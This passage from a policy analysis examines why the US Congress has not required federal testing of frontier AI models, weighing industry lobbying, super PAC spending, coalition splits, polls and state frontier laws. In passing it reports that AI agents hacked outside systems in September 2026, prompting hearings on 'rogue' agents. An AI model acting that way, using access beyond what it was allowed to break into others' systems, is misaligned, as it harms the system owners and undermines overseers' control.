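Meta still spent $5.9 million on lobbying that quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the last quarter of 2025, it had spent $6.5 million and Google $3.35 million, according to Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports overriding state AI laws, spent almost $18 million that quarter, though this covered all the issues that matter to American business. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, also employs lobbyists but has put far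 more money into elections.

These figures support the theory less than their size suggests. Most of the growth came after the 2024 bills had failed, so any lobbying that stopped those bills would have come mainly from older companies such as Meta and Google. Anthropic, which outspent OpenAI in early 2026, was the large developer most openly in favour of stronger rules, so it would be a mistake to count its lobbying alongside Meta's as opposition to a mandate.

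### What the companies asked for

People who argue that the industry turned against regulation usually cite Sam Altman's two appearances before Congress. In May 2023 he asked for a licensing agency. In May 2025 he told Ted Cruz's committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a powerful model would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The two statements are hard to reconcile because a licence is a form of government approval.

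Two months before the second hearing, OpenAI had sent the White House a proposal describing what it wanted instead. Companies would voluntarily give the government access to their models in return for relief from state AI laws. The voluntary testing of 2026 looks much like the first part of that proposal, but Congress refused to grant the relief from state laws.

Other companies took different positions. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to adopt the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against the moratorium that month in The New York Times, calling it too blunt. He asked Congress to make developers publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, a much lighter requirement than government testing.

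In September 2026, Trump resisted calls for oversight from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, which is harder to explain with this theory. If companies had simply been telling politicians what to do, the politicians should have changed their position when the companies did.

A sceptic can answer that a general call for oversight commits a company to nothing, and that its lobbyists can still work on the definitions. OpenAI has done something similar. In June 2023, weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licences, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk" under the AI Act. The September accord also supports this argument, because its signatories only suggested that Congress might one day write their promises into law and did not name a bill.

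### The super PACs

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million as individuals, not on behalf of OpenAI.

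Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that the network spends on Democrats through Think Big, on Republicans through American Mission, and on candidates who support data centres through a late addition, Building the Future. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed found about $81 million raised by the network's super PACs in federal filings. Nonprofit money probably explains part of the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke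 disclosure rules.

Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Its parent nonprofit said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed contributing $20 million, but most of the nonprofit's donors are unknown. Amodei gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. This condition may limit campaign spending less than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other expenses and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

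Meta set up its own political committees, focused on the states. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists $45 million in a national committee and $20 million in a Californian one, both described as dormant, and smaller committees for state races in Texas and Illinois. That money may have worried state legislators, but it does little to explain why Congress has not passed an evaluation law.

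| Network | Main known donors | Raised | Spent on federal races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | $81 million in federal filings; over $140 million with affiliates, by its own account | About $37 million |
| Public First | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent nonprofit | $80 million, by its own account in June | About $27 million |
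| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million in the two largest | Little or nothing; aimed at state races |

By 11 November, groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $36.0 million on federal races in the midterms and groups favouring stronger regulation had spent $26.8 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but that was not true of these races. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of backing rules that would suit its own business. Even if they are right, a member of Congress who wanted stricter rules could expect both support and opposition from AI money.

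### How their candidates did

Both networks spent most heavily on the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, because it wanted to make an example of him. Groups supporting Bores, mainly Public First, spent $19 million, according to Fortune (2026).

Leading the Future paid for advertisements against Bores, who finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told supporters on election night that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. It is unclear whether the advertisements caused the result, since Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

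After that the networks grew cautious. The Intercept analysed filings to late October and found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI that nobody had asked for. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

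Among candidates in competitive races, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, supporting her with nearly $5 million. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Laurie Buckhout, a Republican whom the network had helped win a North Carolina primary, also lost in November.

Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, and he lost to Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored a major state AI law. But it also put $960,000 into the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who then lost the general election (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

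Win rates are weak evidence of whether campaign money stopped the law. By PaidForPolitics' count, about 69 percent of Leading the Future's money in decided general-election races backed the winner, and 77 percent of Public First's did, but a committee can reach such rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) observed that the two networks' advertisements largely avoided AI, so the results are also a poor test of what voters think about it.

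### Did the money deter sponsors?

A super PAC can influence Congress without winning many races if members fear becoming its next target. Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake spent about $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The following summer, 18 Senate Democrats voted for a stablecoin bill the industry wanted. Fear of Fairshake may have moved some of them, though the bill also had Trump's support and Democrats had won changes to it.

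Deterrence is hard to prove, because a member who quietly decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record of the decision, but the network's spending against candidates can be checked. It came to $8.2 million, essentially all of it against Bores. The network spent nothing against any Republican, including Josh Hawley and Jay Obernolte, or against Lori Trahan and the other Democrats on her bill.

The timing also fits the theory poorly. A month after Bores lost on 23 June, three House Democrats and three Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require far more of developers than his state law. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", although, having lost, he had reason to see it that way.

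Still, six sponsors are very few in a House of 435. A member with no strong views on AI could look at the New York primary and decide that the subject was not worth the risk of facing $8 million in opposition spending. That threat was probably greatest between August 2025, when Leading the Future announced its funding, and the November 2026 midterms. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the crypto committees had leverage because lawmakers feared them, and that this leverage has shrunk since the industry spent $64 million against Brown's return to the Senate and he won. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

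None of this can explain why Congress didn't pass such a law in 2023 or 2024, because Leading the Future did not exist when Chuck Schumer was deciding what to bring to the Senate floor.

### Did companies shape the bills?

There is better evidence that companies influence what AI rules contain. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said companies gain influence through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. These are the experts' judgements, and the study did not try to measure whether companies changed any particular law.

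New York's RAISE Act became law despite industry lobbying, but with lower penalties than the legislature had approved. The version passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who negotiated changes before signing the bill that December. The changes cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought much of the text closer to California's law.

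The clearest example of industry pressure in Washington comes from the executive branch. Technology executives objected to a voluntary review of up to 90 days, and Trump's June order allowed only 30, though some of his advisers had objected too.

The bills in Congress also contain features that companies would like. The Thune–Klobuchar bill relies on self-certification, and the July FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their verifiers. But these features may have other origins, since Republicans already preferred light rules and groups such as Fathom support private verifiers on the merits. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the audits in the June draft.

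This kind of influence would more likely produce a weak law than no law. It could explain why Congress passed nothing only if the concessions companies won drove away supporters of a strong bill. Something like that happened in June 2026, when safety groups turned against a bill because it would override state laws, as much of the industry wanted, even though many of the groups supported its audits.

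### Did companies block the bills?

Political scientists have found only a modest link between money and lobbying success. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues through Washington over several years. The side with more resources won only a little more often. The side defending existing policy had a much bigger advantage, because most proposals failed regardless of who paid for the lobbying.

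That finding weakens the claim that industry spending was decisive, since most bills like the FRONTIER Act would have stalled without that spending. It also makes the defeat of the moratorium weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Much of the industry wanted the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, but in that case the companies were trying to change the law. To stop an evaluation mandate, they only have to keep the law as it is, and they may have enough influence to do that even though they could not get the moratorium passed.

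A dispute over chip exports is an example of Congress dropping an AI provision that industry opposed. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the provision, and the final bill in December left it out. The White House also opposed it, so Nvidia may have needed only to encourage officials who already agreed with the company.

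Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their aims, by supplying research, arguments and drafting that busy offices cannot produce themselves. On this theory, companies would help Cruz oppose a mandate more effectively, but their lobbying would not be why he opposed it.

Cruz's record supports that reading, since the industry's endorsements of the AI Safety Institute bill in 2024 did not persuade him to back it. The executives who asked for oversight in 2026 did not persuade Trump either. In both cases, Republican leaders resisted rules that leading companies had said they could accept.

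The theory is more plausible if "the industry" means its investors. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors concentrated first on Trump's incoming administration and turned to Congress after gaining influence over the administration's policy. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, is a venture capitalist. Andreessen and Horowitz kept funding the campaign for lighter rules while Amodei and Altman were asking for stronger ones. When the industry split, Trump's position stayed much closer to the investors'. That could reflect their influence, or it could be the position he had held since repealing Biden's order on his first day back in office.

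## The view that the votes exist but leaders will not schedule one

Populists in both parties believe that Congress would require testing of frontier models if its leaders allowed a vote. Some blame the industry's money for the leaders' reluctance. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, wrote that he did not think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it", according to Newsweek. Others sound more hopeful. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in September 2026 that supporters were "closer than ever to breaking the dam" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

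Leaders can hide majority support for a bill by not scheduling a vote on it, as became clear when a discharge petition forced the House to vote on releasing the Epstein files. Supporters of mandatory AI testing think their bills also have majority support but leaders will not schedule a vote.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill after its introduction

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would make Energy Department testing of advanced AI compulsory, with daily fines for companies that refused. The requirement would begin when a company took steps to start training a model, but the bill's ban on deployment would cover only access outside the company.

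The sponsors tried to appeal to several groups at once. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, presented the programme as a way to track threats to national security, civil liberties and labour protections. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, use by foreign adversaries and the erosion of "healthy labor markets". Testers can check whether a model helps someone break into a computer, but its effect on hiring would be much harder to test because it depends on how employers use the model.

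Other parts of the bill made it harder to win support for. It provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News noted, although the department would have only 90 days to open the programme. It also tells the department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Biometric Update called this perhaps the most controversial clause. A Republican who favoured testing might still refuse to vote for a bill that raised the possibility of the government taking over AI companies.

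Marsha Blackburn joined Blumenthal as a cosponsor in March 2026, but the bill stayed in Ted Cruz's committee without a markup.

In mid-September, after AI agents hacked outside systems, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender obtained. Hawley described the bill to reporters as a small step. He told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

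On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Hawley argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory testing before release. He also announced a different bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The next day he held a hearing on rogue AI agents in the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The subcommittee could not mark up a bill that the Senate had referred to the Commerce Committee.

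Hawley used the hearing mainly to argue for liability, while Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill. One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research, recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use. The other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stayed closer to Trump's position. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody of Florida showed more interest in new rules, asking about incident reporting and transparency. If many Republican senators privately supported compulsory testing, a hearing led by one of its Republican sponsors would have been an easy place for them to say so.

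Hawley and Blumenthal had more success with the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and penalise companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with them. The Judiciary Committee, where both men sit, approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Days later, PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reported that the bill still had no date for a floor vote. Even unanimous committee approval had not won it prompt floor time, which supports the complaint about leaders. But no committee had shown that kind of support for the testing bill.

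### What the members of the coalition want

The alliance behind these efforts extends well beyond Congress. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, helped organise a "Pro-Human" declaration. According to Dawn, its supporters included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, along with progressives, labour unions and faith groups. They agreed on principles such as keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable.

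The institute brought Bannon and Bernie Sanders to the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described the event as an attempt to convince Congress to work faster. Lori Trahan also spoke and said her FRONTIER Act should "just be the start".

Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of technology companies but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. Bannon also did not expect Congress to pass a law. He said it would take too long, so "this is going to have to be executive action" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

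Other conservatives have gone to the president first. In an open letter, a coalition led by the group Humans First asked Trump for an executive order requiring safety tests before release, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Bannon signed it, as did Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They do support compulsory testing, but an executive order would not need a vote in Congress, and a later president could revoke it.

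| Member or group | Main worries | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R) | Rogue agents, children's safety, jobs, electricity prices | Energy Department testing, liability for reckless design, a pause on data centres |
| Marsha Blackburn (R) | Children's safety, artists' rights | Energy Department testing within a single national rulebook, and a right to sue |
| Steve Bannon and Humans First | Power of technology companies, China | An executive order for compulsory testing; Bannon also wants to cut off chips to China |
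| Richard Blumenthal (D) | Infrastructure, civil liberties, labour markets | A vote on the testing bill |
| Bernie Sanders (I) | Job losses, loss of control | A ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI, a treaty with China |
| AFL-CIO | Jobs and workers' rights | No override of state AI laws |
| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Loss of control | A way for people to shut down any powerful model |

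Sanders's proposal goes furthest. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, his bill with Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read broadly, that definition could cover some models already in use. A senator could easily want models tested for hacking ability and still vote against this bill.

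The Lieu–Moran bill covers models that are already causing harm. It would require a "kill switch" that lets people shut down a powerful model, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Because the idea is easy to explain, it appeals to members who distrust each other's wider plans. But a kill switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time, and it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

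Even this idea has competing bills. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies rather than the government to control the switch. He planned to seek unanimous consent for his bill on 16 September, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He thought it was the only feasible option in the near term, and said passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

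### What polls show

Supporters of testing find their best evidence in polls. A Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek after the midterms found that 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. With support for guardrails that high, most Republicans and most Democrats must have been in favour.

However, "guardrails" can mean very different things. Trump had applied the word to himself in September, while Hawley could use it to mean Energy Department testing and Sanders could use it to mean a ban.

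In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked a more specific question. It gave about 3,600 people arguments for and against several proposals, including one to require AI programs that make important decisions about people, in fields such as health care and hiring, to pass a government test before use. Eighty-one percent supported that proposal, including 76 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats. It is closer to an evaluation mandate, but it covers particular uses of AI, as the Thune–Klobuchar bill did. People who support testing a hiring program for bias may not support testing whether a general-purpose model can help with weapons.

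In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Support was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans. Gallup conducted the survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72 percent chose independent experts, more than chose the government. The public may therefore prefer the audits in the FRONTIER Act to the Energy Department testing in Hawley's bill.

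None of these questions measured whether people would change their vote over the issue, which matters more to a member of Congress worried about reelection. Sanders said that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" in the midterms. Jason Williamson, who runs an AI start-up, told Newsweek that the election, like every other, was about the economy (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). Both men have an interest in the answer they gave. The super PACs' advertisements had mostly avoided AI.

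Hawley's reaction to the Republican losses suggests that data centres mattered more to voters than testing did. In November he urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority and called for a national moratorium on building data centres. People who live near a data centre notice the noise and the effect on their electricity bills, but few voters will ever notice whether the government tested a model before its release.

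### Why blocking is easier than passing

The coalition's greatest success was helping to remove the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Members who wanted to protect children, musicians, workers or states' rights could all vote to delete it. They did not have to agree on a replacement, because existing state laws would stay in force.

Senators who favor a mandate would have to agree on the same text to pass one. Suppose 60 senators want some federal oversight of frontier models, but 20 will support only a bill that lets injured people sue, 20 only a bill that overrides state laws, and 20 only a bill that leaves those laws alone. All 60 might vote against a ban on oversight, but no oversight bill could win more than 40 of them, because the last two groups could never vote for the same one. A leader who scheduled a vote would lose it, even though all 60 support regulation.

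The actual disagreements are less rigid than in this example, but they concern some of the same subjects:

- **Liability.** Hawley and Blackburn want companies to answer in court for harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Hawley's subcommittee to adopt strict liability, which makes a developer pay even if it was careful. A company might accept federal testing if passing the test protected it from lawsuits, but that concession would cost the bill the support of people who care most about the right to sue.
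- **Child safety.** The GUARD Act shows that senators can agree on rules for children's chatbots. A bill to test frontier models for weapons and cyber risks would do little for the parents who supported it. Adding chatbot rules might bring those parents in, but would also give companies that run chatbots a reason to fight the whole bill.
- **Jobs.** Sanders warned the assembly that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would collect information about the effect on labour markets but would not prevent a single layoff, so unions have less reason to make it a priority.
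- **Catastrophic risk.** Sanders takes seriously the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Others consider such warnings another form of hype for the industry and would rather deal with everyday harms, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They might support audits for discrimination that most Republicans would reject.
- **Preemption.** The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no clause overriding state laws, while Blackburn's draft would create a single federal rulebook. Adding an override might win over Cruz and Steve Scalise but would lose the AFL-CIO.

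In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argues that preemption is the avoidable part of the problem, and that Congress should set the dispute aside and pass oversight measures with broader support. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for safety laws. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill already takes this approach, but it stalled in committee even without a fight over state laws, so preemption can't be the whole problem.

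The number of competing bills also grew as alarm grew. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. The power to block models went further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Everett and Gold reported that by the end of the month it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that on 7 October, the day Maria Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat released another draft, meant to make it easier to sue developers.

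### Whether there is a hidden majority

Even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus backed a mandate, supporters would need 13 Republicans to end a Senate filibuster. Hawley and Blackburn have endorsed compulsory testing of frontier models. Thom Tillis was willing to turn some of the industry's own rules into law, a weaker commitment. Supporters would have to find about ten more Republicans willing to go against Trump.

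Senators who have the votes for a bill usually try to show it. By February 2024, Blumenthal and Blackburn had gathered more than 60 cosponsors for the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers online platforms' duties to children. That was enough to end a filibuster, and the Senate passed the bill that July. Senators risk little by cosponsoring a bill, and the list gave Chuck Schumer proof that floor time would not be wasted. The same two senators had nothing similar to show John Thune in 2026. This gave Thune an easy reason to wait, although a short list of cosponsors doesn't prove that a bill lacks votes, since some senators don't sign on until a vote is near.

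Polls are weak evidence that a bill has the votes to pass. In April 2013, when about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales, the Senate voted on a bipartisan proposal to expand them. The Democratic majority leader scheduled the vote, but the proposal failed because it won 54 votes and needed 60. Senators from rural states knew that its opponents cared more about the issue than most of its supporters did.

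The claim is more plausible in the House, where there is no filibuster. Three Republicans sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, and a fourth, Celeste Maloy, sponsored the SAFE AI Act. Four Republicans were enough to complete the Epstein discharge petition when every Democrat signed it, so these four sponsors might be able to force a vote on a mandate if all the Democrats joined them. But the four have not backed the same text, and many Democrats objected to the preemption in the FRONTIER Act. Members must also usually wait to use a discharge petition until a bill has been in committee for 30 days on which the House meets. The House was away for most of the three months after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, so a petition could not have forced a vote before the midterms.

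Leaders did keep these bills off the floor, and Cruz blocked a Democratic testing bill in September, but that does not mean any of them would have passed. Roll Call reported that month that no AI safety bill seemed to have "a critical mass of support", and *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map", even within their own parties.

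Neither chamber has ever held a recorded vote on an evaluation mandate. Even the Thune–Klobuchar bill, with its much weaker duties, left committee in 2024 by voice vote, so there is no record of each senator's position. Most members have never had to choose between a particular text and no law. Some who praise testing might oppose a mandate once they saw the penalties, and others who have said nothing might support one if their leaders forced a vote.

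## Testing the explanations against what passed and what did not

Congress has passed some AI laws in recent years, three states have regulated frontier models, and in September 2026 senators faced more pressure to act than ever before. An explanation of why Congress has not required federal evaluation should also fit these events.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Divided committees | AI bills of all kinds stall, especially those that several committees claim |
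| The lost chance of 2023 and 2024 | Proposals that failed then do not succeed later |
| White House and Republican opposition | Bills that Trump supports pass, and bills he opposes get no vote |
| Voluntary testing in place of a law | Interest in a mandate falls as the executive branch does more |
| The dispute over state laws | Bills pass when nobody insists on preemption and stall when someone does |
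| Industry money | Bills that large companies oppose fail or lose their strictest parts |
| Leaders who schedule no vote | Bills with broad support stall before reaching the floor |

### AI measures that became law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is the best comparison because it involved many of the same people as the evaluation bills. Ted Cruz wrote it and Amy Klobuchar was its lead Democratic sponsor, and the two negotiated over AI safety in 2026. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a victim reports it.

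The Senate had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously in the previous Congress. On 13 February 2025 it took the new version out of Cruz's committee and passed it, both by unanimous consent, according to Tech Policy Press. In the House, Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill and the full chamber passed it 409–2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Trump signed it on 19 May, three weeks after the House vote, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) records.

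Trump told Congress that he looked forward to signing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, TikTok and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz and Klobuchar’s Bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears House Committee*. Melania Trump also endorsed it. Critics warned that people could abuse the removal rule to suppress lawful speech, but they had no ally willing to object on the Senate floor.

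| Measure | Committee path | Large companies | Trump | Preemption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Unanimous consent in the Senate; approval by House Energy and Commerce | In favour | In favour | None | Law, May 2025 |
| AI provisions of the 2025 defence bill | Armed Services committees | Little at stake outside defence contracts | Signed the bill | None, after leaders dropped it | Law, December 2025 |
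| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Senate Commerce, no markup | Probably opposed | Against new rules | None | No vote |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Two House committees, no markup | Divided | Against new rules | Some state duties on developers | No vote |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act weakens the view that Congress's committees cannot handle AI. It went to committees chaired by Cruz and Guthrie, as did most of the later evaluation bills, and became law four months after the session began. But it was a much simpler bill. It created one crime and one duty for platforms, while the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 ran to 269 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Lawmakers could also point to particular victims, such as a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her.

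The law has no preemption clause, so state laws on the same images still apply, as *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the association of state attorneys general (NAAG), explains. Cruz wrote this law, yet he later objected to a testing bill partly because it did not address state laws. He therefore does not insist on preemption in every AI law. He seems to want it when a law regulates how companies develop AI, an area where California and New York had acted before Congress.

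Congress has also used defence bills to legislate on testing, within limits. The defence act that became law in January 2021 required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The December 2025 act required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing the AI models it uses. Both acts placed the duty on a federal agency. Congress has not yet used a defence bill to make developers submit their commercial models for testing.

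These laws fit the White House and industry explanations equally well, because Trump and the large companies were on the same side, or at least not opposed. But Trump's support is not enough by itself. In late 2025 he asked for a single federal standard while House leaders were trying to add preemption to the defence bill, and they still had to drop the provision.

### How three states passed frontier laws

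State legislatures faced much of the same lobbying as Congress, often from the same companies. California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It also would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting the model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did eight California Democrats in the U.S. House, including Scott Peters, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act two years later.

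Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and asked a group of academics for advice. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, then used their report to write SB 53, which relies on public disclosure and incident reports. He left out SB 1047's ban on risky releases and its shutdown requirement. A version from July 2025 would still have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the audits. Anthropic endorsed the final bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

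Governor Kathy Hochul weakened New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Her changes removed that ban and reduced the penalties. Neither governor gave in to federal pressure, however. Cruz had vowed in September 2025 to revive the ten-year moratorium, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that does require audits.

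| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents | Kept | Kept | Included |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | In the vetoed 2024 bill, not in SB 53 | Removed before signature | Not included |
| Independent audits | Removed in 2025 | Not in the final law | Included |

Democrats controlled the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states, and none of their senates needed 60 percent of members to end debate. Preemption could not divide the sponsors either, because a state cannot override other states' laws. The states acted easily without these federal obstacles, which supports the explanations that depend on them. But because nearly all the obstacles were absent at once, the comparison does not show which mattered most.

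California's experience gives less support to the committee explanation, because a bill there normally has to pass a policy committee and a spending committee in each chamber, so several committees can delay it too. It also shows that a failed attempt need not be the last, since Wiener lost in 2024 and won in 2025 with the same governor and the same party in control. Supporters of a federal law lost their Senate majority between the two attempts, which explains what followed better than the lost time does.

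The state laws only partly support the industry explanation. Companies did not prevent the laws, but the provisions most likely to be removed before a governor signed were audits and bans on release, which are also the closest to an evaluation mandate. Lobbying may not fully explain those removals, because Newsom and Hochul had their own reasons to want lighter laws, including the jobs and taxes that AI companies bring to their states. Still, California and New York chose disclosure without facing a filibuster or Trump, so a federal mandate might not pass easily even if both obstacles were gone.

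### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Congress had already tried to trade a federal standard for an override of state laws. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. The bill would have limited how companies collect and use personal data and replaced most state privacy laws, including California's. Frank Pallone, the Democratic chairman, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican, had negotiated it.

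The bill never reached the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, said it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, did not take up the bill because she thought its enforcement was too weak. Democrats held the House, the Senate and the White House at the time, and President Biden had asked for a privacy law.

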